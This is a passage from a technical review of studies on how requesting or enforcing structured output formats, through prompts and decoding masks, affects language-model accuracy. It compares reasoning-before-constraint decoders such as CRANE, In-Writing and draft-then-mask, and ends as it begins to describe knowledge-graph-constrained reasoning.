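- **Format enforced.** The prompt is the same as when the format is only requested, and a mask enforces it.

The prompt accounts for any difference in accuracy between freeform and requested output, and the mask accounts for any further difference when the format is enforced.

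Malformed output still earned credit if its answer was right. Lee and colleagues first extracted mathematics answers with a fixed program, but it missed many correct answers inside format markup. When they replaced it with a model that judged whether two expressions were equivalent, the average accuracy loss on mathematics fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent loss had come from the scoring.

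The table gives accuracy averaged over the three reasoning tasks and four formats, with changes in percentage points.

| Model | Freeform accuracy | Change, format requested | Change, format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
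| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano (closed) | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open models lost accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, even without a decoding mask. When the prompt contained both a grammar and examples, the average loss was 3.9 points, and adding the mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. Across the six models, three tasks and four formats, 39 of the 72 combinations showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of those, the prompt alone caused a significant loss. The mask had a significant effect in 15, including the other three.

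Across the open models, the mask raised the share of outputs in a valid format from 55.7 to 92.2 percent, but accuracy fell from 57.3 to 55.7 percent. Freeform output was 61.5 percent accurate.

Among the newer closed models, three lost no accuracy on average when asked for a specific format. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast even did better on the logic puzzles when they had to fill in a template. In a sample of puzzles they solved only in a structured format, most of the freeform failures were genuine reasoning errors. The template may have made the models work through the clues more systematically. Lee and colleagues can't say why these models handle format requests better, because the developers don't disclose how they trained them.

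Open models may lose accuracy in structured formats because the formats change how much reasoning they write. About 71 percent of structured outputs were shorter than the freeform answer to the same question, and the median difference was 162 tokens. When a model had answered a question correctly in freeform, its structured answer was wrong 24.1 percent of the time without a mask and 25.9 percent with one. The error rate was above 40 percent where the length had changed most in either direction.

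These flips overstate the loss in accuracy. Losing 24.1 percent of the right answers would lower accuracy by about 15 points, but the net loss without a mask was about 4 points, so wrong answers that became right must have made up the difference. The models also sampled at temperature 1 with one attempt per question, so some answers would have changed even between two identical freeform runs.

### Cases where masking adds a clear loss

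The average effect of the mask is small partly because gains and losses cancel out. On mathematics problems in JSON, the six open models lost an average of 6.6 points with the prompt alone and 11.0 points with a mask, so the mask accounted for about 40 percent of the 11.0-point loss. With a prompt that gave examples but no grammar, the mask increased SmolLM3 3B's loss from 4.0 to 24.2 points. With the same kind of prompt in XML, the mask reduced Nemotron 3 Nano's loss from 44.9 to 1.9 points.

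SmolLM3's extra loss likely occurs because the mask forces its outputs into a format they often don't follow otherwise. Averaged over all tasks and formats, only 36 percent of its unmasked outputs were valid, so many of the outputs in its "format requested" condition may have been close to freeform answers.

The largest drop was in a closed model, GPT-5.4 nano. On mathematics problems in XML, it lost 2.7 points without a mask and 59.4 with one. In LaTeX, it lost 2.3 and 28.7 points. With the mask on, the model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem, and its outputs shrank to less than half their usual length. JSON caused no such problem. With the same XML prompt and mask, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7 percent and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5 percent. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model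 for structured output in JSON and that the training didn't carry over to other grammars. Developers therefore have reason to test a mask with the exact model and format they plan to use, because good results with an earlier version may not hold for a newer one.

### Writing quality, second passes and hidden reasoning

Lee and colleagues also asked models to write in LaTeX, without a mask, and had GPT-5.2 grade the results. Scores fell by 6.8 points for Qwen3 32B, 13.7 for Qwen3 8B and 4.8 for GPT-5 nano. To check whether the LaTeX commands themselves had lowered the grades, the researchers removed them and had the bare text graded again. The losses were then 7.8, 10.1 and 4.0 points, which suggests that most of the decline was in the writing itself. Since the decoder never blocked a token, this loss of quality comes from the request for a format.

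The experiments tested two remedies. In the two-pass method, the model first answers freely and then rewrites its answer in the required format. In extended thinking, the model writes a long hidden draft before its visible reply. The table compares each remedy with a single structured pass without hidden reasoning, across the same 72 combinations of open model, task and format.

| Remedy | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average change |
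|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes | 42 | 2 | +6.8 points |
| Extended thinking | 43 | 11 | +9.2 points |

The two-pass method raised accuracy by more than the format had lowered it. The second prompt contained the question as well as the first answer, which may have let the model correct mistakes. On the science questions, for example, Qwen3 8B finished 7 points above its freeform score. Accuracy also depended on what the second prompt said about the format. On the logic puzzles, Qwen3 8B scored 36 points below freeform when that prompt gave a LaTeX grammar without an example, and 4.5 points above freeform when it gave an example instead of the grammar.

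Extended thinking helped most with mathematics, where 22 of 24 combinations improved and none got worse. Models wrote similar amounts of hidden reasoning whether or not the prompt asked for a format, and they rarely mentioned the format in it. Extended thinking didn't eliminate the loss from formatting on writing tasks. Qwen3 32B lost 8.4 points with it and 6.8 without, while the two-pass method cut the loss to 0.5.

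### Matched prompts and validity constraints

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published experiments alongside their proof that a mask on the final answer can't make a correct answer that the mask allows less likely. They also kept the prompt fixed while switching masks on and off. They used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, ten to solve problems and one to extract answers. The problems came from GSM8K, Last Letter, a harder version of Last Letter with eight names, and the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

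The format constraint alone allowed any string as the answer. The validity constraint also required the answer to be a non-negative integer for GSM8K, a number in the competition's range for AIME, four letters for Last Letter, and eight letters for its longer version.

The table shows Last Letter accuracy when the model reasoned freely and then wrote its answer as JSON in the same reply. The mask was active only while the model wrote the JSON.

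| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 50.1% | 63.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| Average of all ten models | 64.6% | 66.2% | 74.5% |

Telling the decoder how many letters the answer has accounted for 8.3 points of the 9.9-point average gain. It also accounted for all of the largest gain from a validity constraint, 17.4 points for Llama 3 8B. On the eight-name version, the length constraint added an average of 7.8 points, compared with 1.1 for the format constraint. The researchers separated the effects of length and format only on the Last Letter tasks, so the contribution of the numerical ranges is unknown.

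The length rule mostly repaired answers that didn't match the model's own reasoning. In one case, the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya". The mask prevented it from stopping after three letters, so it wrote "oyaa". In another, it wrote "H E N E" with spaces, which a more lenient scorer would have accepted without a mask. On GSM8K, the typical repair turned "28.00" into "28". These corrections are useful, but the reasoning was already right in each case. A length rule can't help when the model has picked the wrong letters, and a developer often won't know the answer's length in advance.

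The pattern reversed when the reasoning had to go inside the JSON object. The format constraint raised average Last Letter accuracy from 39.0 to 50.2 percent, and the length rule added only 2.8 points. Most of the gain from the format constraint came from strict scoring, which rejected even valid JSON inside Markdown code markers. Gemma 2 9B scored 86.7 percent on GSM8K with format and validity constraints but zero without a mask, because only 0.2 percent of its unmasked replies parsed.

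The output layout still affected accuracy when both layouts were decoded with masks. On GSM8K, Qwen3 1.7B scored 63.4 percent when it reasoned inside JSON and 75.8 percent when it reasoned freely first. Gemma 2 9B scored 86.7 percent with either layout. On Last Letter, Qwen3 8B did slightly better when it reasoned inside JSON, scoring 79.6 percent compared with 76.4 percent.

A smaller test measured the effect of a mask that contradicts the prompt. The researchers asked four models to label film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative". Accuracy was almost unchanged when the mask allowed only those two words, but fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points when a second mask allowed only substitutes such as "Good" or "Disappointing". The no-harm theorem doesn't cover the second mask, because it blocks the answer that the prompt asks for.

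The reasoning constraint, a fixed opening of "Let's think step by step", had mixed effects. On GSM8K, changes ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.5. On AIME, three models gained between 1.1 and 2.4 points, while Qwen3.5 4B fell 6.6 points, from 62.2 to 55.6 percent. AIME has 30 problems a year, so that loss is about two problems, and this model's scores varied by 3 to 6 points between runs. The results don't show that the phrase reliably helps or harms. They are also weak evidence about stricter rules, since a fixed opening leaves every later step unconstrained.

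### Schema size and spare capacity

Prompts for JSON output are usually longer and more detailed than freeform prompts, so the extra instructions, rather than the JSON format, might distract the model. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested this with a prose control. The basic prompt was an 82-character instruction to think step by step. The 1,774-character JSON prompt required a restatement of the problem, lists of known and unknown values, a strategy, numbered steps with checks, and a final answer. The 1,280-character prose prompt required the same content but let the model write it as normal text. The table gives accuracy on 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH collection, averaged over three runs.

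| Model | Basic prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Detailed instructions lowered the two weaker models' accuracy by 8 to 9 points, and putting the content into JSON lowered it by another 19 to 28. On GSM8K, which was easy for all the models, JSON changed accuracy by at most 4 points. Fan concludes that a format lowers accuracy when a model has little capacity left after solving the problem.

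Much of Haiku's loss came from the limit of 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49 percent of its JSON replies. With a limit of 8,192, its accuracy rose to 84.0 percent, above its detailed-prose score under the smaller limit. GPT-4o mini never reached the limit and gained almost nothing from a higher one, so its loss must have another cause.

Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored much higher with a simpler schema, which had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, than with the full schema. Haiku scored 90.3 percent with the simpler schema and 55.3 percent with the full one, while GPT-4o mini scored 58.3 and 36.3 percent. The simpler schema's scores were close to those from the basic prompt in the same experiment, which were 86.0 percent for Haiku and 59.0 percent for GPT-4o mini. A schema with only an answer field, which leaves no room for reasoning, reduced GPT-4o's score from 56.3 to 17.0 percent.

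Fan read 81 replies in which a model had solved the problem with the basic prompt but failed with the full JSON schema. In 30 the model had skipped part of the reasoning, in 22 it had made an arithmetic error, and in 21 it had taken a wrong approach. This analysis comes closest to measuring logical errors, since the other experiments score only final answers. All the replies in the experiment were readable, which suggests that a demanding format can cause such errors even when the output is legal.

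Anthropic's Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the study, fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on AIME problems when it had to use JSON. Fan treats this as evidence that requiring JSON also lowers the accuracy of the best closed models. Opus solved ten problems only without JSON and three only with it, a difference that isn't statistically significant (p = 0.092).

The Sonnet result is also less certain than it appears in the table. When Fan later repeated the full-schema test, Sonnet scored 60 and 63 percent instead of 93, while its other scores stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's servers but offers no direct evidence.

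"Capacity" is also an inference. Haiku and Sonnet had almost the same accuracy with the basic prompt, so no one could have predicted from accuracy alone that only Haiku would struggle. Fan points out that Haiku needed about seven times as many tokens as Sonnet to solve the same problems, which may be a better sign of how much spare capacity a model has.

### A study that found almost no effect

Fan cites a study that seems to contradict the idea of a format tax. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. They gave GPT-4o eight sets of problems and asked for plain text, JSON, XML or YAML. They also varied the role the prompt assigned to the model, such as a detective or a chef, to separate the effect of the format from that of the instructions.

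The 48 scenarios are really 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two thresholds of statistical significance, 0.05 and 0.1. The five exceptions come from three combinations:

| Task and format | Plain text | Structured | Significant at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled Objects, JSON | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Last Letter, YAML | 94.0% | 97.7% | 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Predicting whether code compiles, YAML | 83.1% | 79.1% | 0.1 only |

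In 24 tests, Yuan and colleagues found two significant effects of format at the 0.05 threshold and three at 0.1. If format had no effect, that many tests would produce about one false positive at 0.05 and two or three at 0.1, so even these few results could be due to chance.

However, a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out an effect. Six of the eight tasks used small samples, from 40 questions to a few hundred. On a set of 40 questions about computer networks, accuracy rose from 25 percent in plain text to 33 percent in JSON, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On GSM8K and Shuffled Objects, GPT-4o answered at least 95 percent of the questions correctly, which leaves little room to detect a difference. The best evidence for a negligible effect comes from two sets of 1,782 statements about bank customers, where accuracy never changed by more than about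 2 percentage points.

In these tests the prompt alone set the format. In a separate test with function calling, in which the model fills in named fields, seven of the eight tasks again showed no effect, and accuracy on Last Letter rose from 94.0 to 97.1 percent. Format affected smaller models more often, in 7 of 24 scenarios.

### Real disagreements and different baselines

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparisons that measure different things.

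| Study | What changes between conditions | Mask tested? | How malformed output counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | Prompt and decoder together | JSON mode, assumed to mask | Another model looks for the answer |
| Kurt | Mask only | Yes | A text pattern looks for the answer |
| Lee and colleagues | Prompt, then mask | Yes | Right if the answer is right |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Mask only | Yes | Wrong |
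| Fan | Prompt, schema and token limit | No | A program looks for the final number |
| Yuan and colleagues | Prompt | No | GPT-4o produced none |

Lee and colleagues found that masks slightly lower accuracy, while Nguyen and colleagues found that they raise it. The difference in scoring explains most of this gap. If Lee and colleagues had counted malformed outputs as wrong, and if valid outputs were right as often as malformed ones, accuracy would have been roughly 0.557 × 57.3 = 32 percent without a mask and 0.922 × 55.7 = 51 percent with one. Masking would then have raised accuracy by 19 points instead of lowering it by 1.6. Strict scoring suits a system that discards anything it can't parse, while lenient scoring measures whether the model could still solve the problem.

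Differences in test setup can also account for the conflicting results for Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues found that formats didn't hurt it, but they used a simple schema and allowed 8,192 tokens. Fan measured a loss of 36 points, but found no loss with a simple schema. The null results for GPT-4o are consistent with this explanation, because Yuan and colleagues used only two fields and several easy tasks.

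Tam and colleagues were right that asking for a format can reduce accuracy, since Lee and colleagues used better controls and found the same effect in newer open models. Their results don't show that masking was the main cause. Kurt was right about the prompts, but his experiment can't separate the benefit of the format from that of the four-letter rule.

Studies disagree on whether a mask harms reasoning when it is active from the first token. Lee and colleagues found substantial extra losses on mathematics in several small open models, even with lenient scoring and identical prompts. Nguyen and colleagues never saw accuracy fall when they added a format constraint, but under their strict scoring, a gain in readable output could have offset a loss in reasoning. The mask also had little to remove in models that already wrote valid JSON. Rescoring Nguyen and colleagues' outputs leniently would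 help settle the question.

Researchers also disagree about why prompting for a format lowers accuracy. Lee and colleagues link the loss to changes in output length, most often shorter outputs. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o mini wrote more with the full JSON schema than with the basic prompt (852 tokens compared with 752) and still lost 26 points. The model may have spent tokens on the extra fields that it would otherwise have used for the calculation, but neither experiment counted the calculation tokens separately.

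## Experiments that let the model reason freely before constraining the answer

A strict format lowers accuracy most when it leaves the model no room to reason. On hard problems from the MATH collection, Fan found that GPT-4o mini scored 60 percent when it could reason freely, 51 percent in a JSON mode with no schema, and 10 percent when it had to fit its reply into the arguments of a function call. The replies averaged 752, 436 and 328 tokens, respectively.

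The expressivity theorem suggests fixing the problem by letting the model reason in ordinary text and applying the mask only to the answer. Three groups have built decoders on this idea. The decoders differ in what turns the mask on and how much of the output it covers.

### Three procedures

CRANE, by Banerjee and colleagues, turns the grammar on and off at delimiters, such as `<<` and `>>`:

1. Let the model write without a mask.
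2. When it writes `<<`, apply the grammar to whatever follows.
3. When the masked part ends with `>>`, turn the mask off.
4. Repeat until the model writes the end token.

The prompt tells the model to put every calculation between the delimiters, so the mask also covers intermediate formulas. In the cafeteria problem, the model might write "There are `<<23 - 20>>` apples left", and the grammar would apply only to the subtraction.

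Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, call their method In-Writing. It turns the mask on once:

1. Let the model write without a mask, and compare each new token with a set of trigger tokens.
2. At a trigger, discard that token and start masking with the rule for the answer, such as a JSON object with one field.
3. Stop when the object is complete.

In the version they recommend, the end token is the only trigger. When the model would normally stop, the decoder makes it add the JSON object first.

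Draft-conditioned constrained decoding uses two passes, as Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Structured Generation in LLMs*:

1. Ask a model to answer the question in free text. This is the draft.
2. Give the question and the draft to the same model or a smaller one.
3. Mask its output from the first token, and return only that output.

A developer can also generate several drafts, convert each one, and keep the output with the largest product of allowed masses.

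| | CRANE | In-Writing | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask starts | At each `<<` | When the model would stop | At the first token of the second pass |
| Mask covers | Every formula between delimiters | The final answer | The whole final output |
| Text returned | Reasoning and formulas | Reasoning, then the answer | The structured output only |
| Main way to fail | The model never writes `<<` | The reasoning fills the token limit | The draft is wrong or incomplete |

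### The car-hire problem

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate CRANE with a problem about hiring a vehicle. The customer gets some hours free, pays a set price for the first paid hour, and pays a multiple of that price for each later hour. The model must write a formula for the total. If H is the length of the hire, f the number of free hours, c the price of the first paid hour and m the multiplier, the correct formula is

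c + (H − f − 1) × m × c

With a mask from the first token and no room for reasoning, the model wrote a formula equivalent to

(H − f) × c + f × c + (H − f − 1) × m × c

This formula satisfies the grammar, but it charges for the free hours and charges twice for most of the paid hours. For an eight-hour hire with two free hours, a first-hour price of $10 and a multiplier of 2, the correct total is $110, but the masked formula gives $180.

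With free reasoning and no mask, the model found the correct formula but calculated H with `total_seconds()`, a Python function for time differences. The grammar doesn't include that function, so the checking software couldn't parse the answer. Under CRANE, the mask was already active when the model first worked out the length of the hire. The model wrote `int(end_hour - start_hour)` there and reused it in its final formula, which was correct and allowed by the grammar.

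### CRANE's results on algebra and logic

The car-hire problem comes from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school problems with variables in place of names and numbers. Banerjee and colleagues tested nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used greedy decoding, eight worked examples and a limit of 600 tokens. A program called Z3 checked whether each formula was equivalent to the reference solution. The table gives averages over the nine models.

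| Method | Accuracy | Parseable formulas | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula only, no mask | 27.0% | 86.0% | 38 |
| Formula only, mask | 28.3% | 96.2% | 26 |
| Free reasoning, no mask | 31.6% | 88.9% | 185 |
| CRANE | 36.7% | 93.7% | 196 |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the mask when the model can reason. CRANE was more accurate for every model, by 2 to 10 points. The share of parseable formulas rose by about as much as accuracy did, so many of the gains may be repairs like the one in the car-hire problem. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3 points with no change in its parse rate, so repairs can't explain all the gains. The mask also restricted variable names to those in the problem, a validity constraint that may have helped. All the scores are whole percentages, which suggests a test set of 100 problems, so the smallest gain may be only two problems.

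CRANE used about seven times as many tokens as generating only a masked formula, but just 6 percent more than free reasoning. Sampling three free answers from Llama 3.1 8B took 608 tokens, compared with 170 for a single CRANE answer. At least one of the three was right on 35 percent of problems, compared with 33 percent for the CRANE answer, but a developer would still need a way to pick the right one.

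The second test used 203 problems from FOLIO, in which the model translates a short English argument into formal logic. The theorem prover Prover9 then determines whether the conclusion follows. The table shows results averaged over Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Accuracy | Translations that compile | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning, no mask | 29.2% | 60.8% | 451 |
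| Mask from the first token | 35.0% | 83.6% | 668 |
| CRANE | 39.9% | 83.1% | 622 |

The ordinary mask beat free reasoning here because the unmasked models often wrote logic that didn't compile. CRANE gained another 5 points, or about ten problems, without making more translations compile. The grammar for the ordinary mask allowed comments, so the model could do some reasoning in both masked conditions.

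Prover9 can only work with the formulas it receives. If a model mistranslates a premise but the verdict stays the same, the error goes unnoticed.

### What a trigger at the end adds

Nguyen and colleagues reran the tasks from *Let Me Speak Freely?* with the original prompts, which did not describe the JSON format used for In-Writing. They tested nine open models with up to 9 billion parameters and averaged the results over nine prompt wordings. For the six models with published parse rates, the table shows GSM8K accuracy when the prompt included no worked examples. "Text pattern" and "parser model" are two ways of extracting the answer from the free reply.

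| Model | Free replies with a parseable answer | Text pattern | Parser model | Mask from the first token | In-Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47% | 34.8% | 73.7% | 66.9% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 71% | 62.7% | 86.9% | 86.5% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 91.7% | 89.8% | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 62% | 46.5% | 70.5% | 69.1% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 95% | 88.1% | 90.2% | 88.6% | 90.7% |
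| Qwen3.5 9B | 98% | 89.9% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 93.4% |

The model writes the same reasoning in the text-pattern, parser-model and In-Writing conditions, so any difference in their scores comes from how the answer is extracted. In-Writing scored 41 points higher than the text pattern with Qwen3 1.7B, whose free replies often had no parseable answer, but only 0.1 points higher with Qwen3 8B, whose replies always had one. With four worked examples in the prompt, the 1.7B model's gain fell to 0.7 points.

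Comparing In-Writing with a mask applied from the first token is more informative about reasoning. In-Writing was 2 to 9 points more accurate on GSM8K, but Qwen3 8B did better on Last Letter with the mask on throughout (78.4 percent compared with 74.0). In the parse-rate tests, every In-Writing reply had a legal answer, and the answer object usually added 5 to 20 tokens.

Nguyen and colleagues report a gain of up to 27 points. The largest gap over the parser model is on a diagnosis task, where Gemma 2 9B scored 50.1 percent with In-Writing and 22.9 percent with the parser. The parser did badly on that task, and an ordinary mask scored 53.0 percent, higher than In-Writing.

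Accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of trigger. In a version with additional triggers, which could include an opening brace, the mask sometimes started in the middle of the reasoning, and Qwen3.5 9B scored 61.9 percent on GSM8K instead of 93.4 percent.

Nguyen and colleagues also report higher scores for In-Writing than for CRANE on GSM-Symbolic, with 59 percent compared with 33 for Llama 3.1 8B and 77 compared with 45 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. These scores aren't comparable, because Nguyen and colleagues graded their own outputs by hand but took CRANE's scores from the original paper. Grading by hand was justified, since some reference solutions are faulty. One problem asks how long fog takes to cover a city y miles wide if it covers every d miles in t minutes, and the reference solution rounds y/d down to a whole number. If the fog covers 3 miles every 10 minutes and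 the city is 10 miles wide, the reference solution gives 30 minutes, but the correct time is a little over 33.

Grading probably explains much of the gap. In CRANE's tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 30 percent when reasoning freely without a mask. Because 95 percent of its formulas parsed, better extraction could have added at most 5 points. The rest of the difference from In-Writing's 59 percent must come from the grading or from small changes to the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues do identify one fault in CRANE's grammar, which has no `round()` function and therefore blocks the natural answer to problems that require rounding.

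### Why a draft raises the allowed mass

The allowed mass depends on the preceding text as well as on the rule. Suppose a schema requires an opening brace, so the rule permits the same tokens whatever the prompt contains. If the model gives the brace a probability of only 0.01, masking that step adds a penalty of −log 0.01 = 4.6. If the prompt already contains a worked answer and the model only has to convert it, the brace might have a probability of 0.9, which lowers the penalty to 0.1.

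Reddy and colleagues bound how much accuracy can change for a given total cost. If illegal outputs score zero, the expected score under a mask differs from the unmasked model's by at most the square root of half the total cost. A total cost of 0.1 limits the difference to about 22 points, but at a cost of 2 the limit reaches 100 points and the bound is no longer useful. Even when the difference is small, the masked score will be low if the unmasked model rarely writes an answer that is both legal and correct.

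In the earlier example, the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81, the allowed mass without a draft stayed below 0.53 at every token and was close to zero for the first few. With a draft, the probability of the correct answer, 14, rose to almost 1.

On GSM8K, they measured confidence instead of allowed mass. The average probability for Llama 3.2 3B rose from 0.393 with an ordinary mask to 0.527 with a draft. This fits their account but doesn't confirm it, because a model that copies a wrong answer from a draft will also be confident. Asking for JSON could also make the brace more likely, even without a draft.

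### Results with drafts

Reddy and colleagues tested six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They counted an answer only if it was both correct and in the required format, and their main results don't report correctness and formatting separately. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Dataset | Prompt with examples, no mask | Mask from the first token | Draft, then mask |
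|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.8% | 64.5% | 77.8% |
| MATH-500 | 30.1% | 29.0% | 41.9% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 24.8% | 18.5% | 32.0% |
| FOLIO | 0.2% | 19.5% | 24.3% |

On GSM8K and MATH-500, the schema had a field for steps, so the model could reason even when the mask was on from the start. Writing the reasoning outside JSON first still added 13 points. The gain on GSM-Symbolic is harder to interpret because the masked baseline could write only a formula. Gains also varied widely between models. On GSM8K, a draft added 24.6 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B but only 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B.

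A draft requires extra tokens, but it improves accuracy more than extra sampling does. When Reddy and colleagues took a majority vote over 13 masked answers, GSM8K accuracy reached 73 percent, compared with 78 percent from a single draft. On MATH-500, the vote reached 37 percent and the single draft 42 percent. A small model can handle the second pass. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the drafts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model converted them, GSM8K accuracy was about 91 percent, roughly the same as when the larger model did both.

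Drafts may improve writing too. The researchers asked for summaries of at most 256 tokens, and another language model chose the draft-based ones about 80 percent of the time. The test limited only length, so the result may not apply to constraints that enforce a grammar.

### Reasoning that never reaches an answer

Free reasoning can use up the token limit before the model answers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-8B scored 27.2 percent on GSM8K with free-form output, although it normally scores about 92. Someone had left its extended reasoning mode on, and the limit cut off its replies. The run appeared to show a 27-point effect of format, which disappeared with the mode off. Similar limits could affect comparisons between these decoders. In CRANE's FOLIO test, one model's outputs under the ordinary mask averaged 776 tokens, and the limit was 800.

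Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, measured how often the switch from free reasoning to a masked answer fails. In their task, the model must copy a text exactly and mark parts of it, such as people's names. The mask starts when the model closes its reasoning section. If a model can skip that section, the decoder must also allow for a direct answer. Otherwise, the closing marker may never appear, and the whole answer would be left unmasked.

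Only 56 of 255,312 outputs failed, all because a model ran out of tokens or never closed its reasoning. But with long inputs, up to 5.5 percent of outputs in one setting never moved from reasoning to an answer. The mask kept the copied text and labels legal, but the models still often chose the wrong ones. In a set of news stories, they labelled 31.7 percent of correctly marked organisations as locations.

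### Whether the answer matches the reasoning

A model can reason to one answer and then write a different one once its output is constrained. Nguyen and colleagues give two examples from GSM8K. In one, the reasoning ends with $52,500 but the JSON answer is 52, probably because the rule for whole numbers blocked the comma. In the other, the reasoning ends with 0 but the JSON answer is 30. The correct answers were 25,000 and 10, so the reasoning and the JSON answer were both wrong each time, and accuracy scores don't reveal that they contradicted each other.

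None of the three studies reports how often this happens. The closest measurement compares In-Writing with the parser model on identical reasoning. The table shows the range across seven models.

| Task | Only In-Writing was right | Only the parser model was right |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2–2.8% | 0.2–1.9% |
| Last Letter | 5.0–11.8% | 0–1.3% |
| Shuffled Objects | 0.4–3.5% | 0.4–3.9% |

When only the parser was right, the masked answer had usually lost something recoverable from the reasoning. Such cases were rare, but the figures leave out cases where both answers were wrong in different ways. They also don't measure agreement exactly, because either method can correct an answer while extracting it, for example by removing the spaces between letters on Last Letter.

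The final output can also misstate the reasoning in the draft, because the model writes a new version of the steps in the second pass. The user may never see the draft. Reddy and colleagues show examples in which the two versions match, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### Errors in the reasoning itself

Even perfect agreement wouldn't guarantee sound reasoning. In-Writing and the draft method apply no mask to the reasoning. CRANE checks the notation of intermediate formulas but not whether they follow from the problem, so it would accept a formula that adds the free hours instead of subtracting them.

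In the main example in *Thinking Before Constraining*, Llama 3 8B reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Five dancers swap partners several times, and the model must work out who ends up with Bob. After the first swap, Eve is dancing with Sam and Claire with Lola. Bob then swaps with Eve, so he should be with Sam, but the model pairs him with Lola. By the end of its reasoning, it has both Bob and Claire dancing with Helga. Helga is Bob's actual partner, and the mask turns this into the correct option, A. The answer satisfies the constraint and matches the model's conclusion, but a check on each step would have rejected the reasoning at the second swap.

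## Experiments that restrict reasoning to paths in a knowledge graph

A mask on the final answer can't catch a false step in the reasoning, such as the wrong partner in the dance example. Catching one during decoding requires a record to check each intermediate claim against. For factual questions, several groups have used a knowledge graph as that record and let the model write only chains of facts that the graph contains.

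### Questions that take more than one fact

Triples in a knowledge graph, such as (Lou Seal, mascot of, San Francisco Giants), form a path when they share an entity, and each triple in the path counts as one hop. Answering a multi-hop question takes at least two hops. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (Li and Song, 2026) discusses a question from a standard test set that asks when the team with the mascot Lou Seal last won the World Series. The first hop leads from Lou Seal to the Giants, and the second leads from the Giants to the 2014 World Series.

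Most of the experiments use two sets of questions about Freebase, a large general-purpose graph. WebQSP questions need one or two hops, while those in Complex WebQuestions need up to four. Researchers usually report hit rate and F1. A hit means that at least one right answer appears among the system's predictions. F1 penalizes both wrong answers and missing right ones, so a system that lists many guesses can have a high hit rate and a low F1.

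### Graph-constrained reasoning

The best-known method comes from Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*. It uses two language models and works as follows:

1. Find the entities that the question mentions, search the graph outwards from them, and collect every path of up to two hops.
2. Write each path as a line of text, split it into tokens, and store all the paths in a trie.
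3. Give the question to a small model and mask every token that doesn't continue a path in the trie. Beam search keeps the ten most probable paths.
4. At the end of each path, turn the mask off and let the model write a tentative answer.
5. Give the question, the ten paths and the ten tentative answers to a larger general-purpose model, which writes the final answer.

The mask is active only in step 3. The tentative and final answers are free text, so they can name something that appears in none of the paths.

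Luo and colleagues first trained the small model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, on about 210,000 examples. For each example, they took a question with a known answer and found a shortest path in the graph from an entity in the question to the answer. The model learned to write that path and then the answer.

The system uses the graph only through the mask, so its prompts stay short. On WebQSP, it used 231 input tokens and 3.6 seconds per question. An agent that explored the graph through repeated model calls used about 7,000 tokens and 16 seconds.

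### Decoding on Graphs

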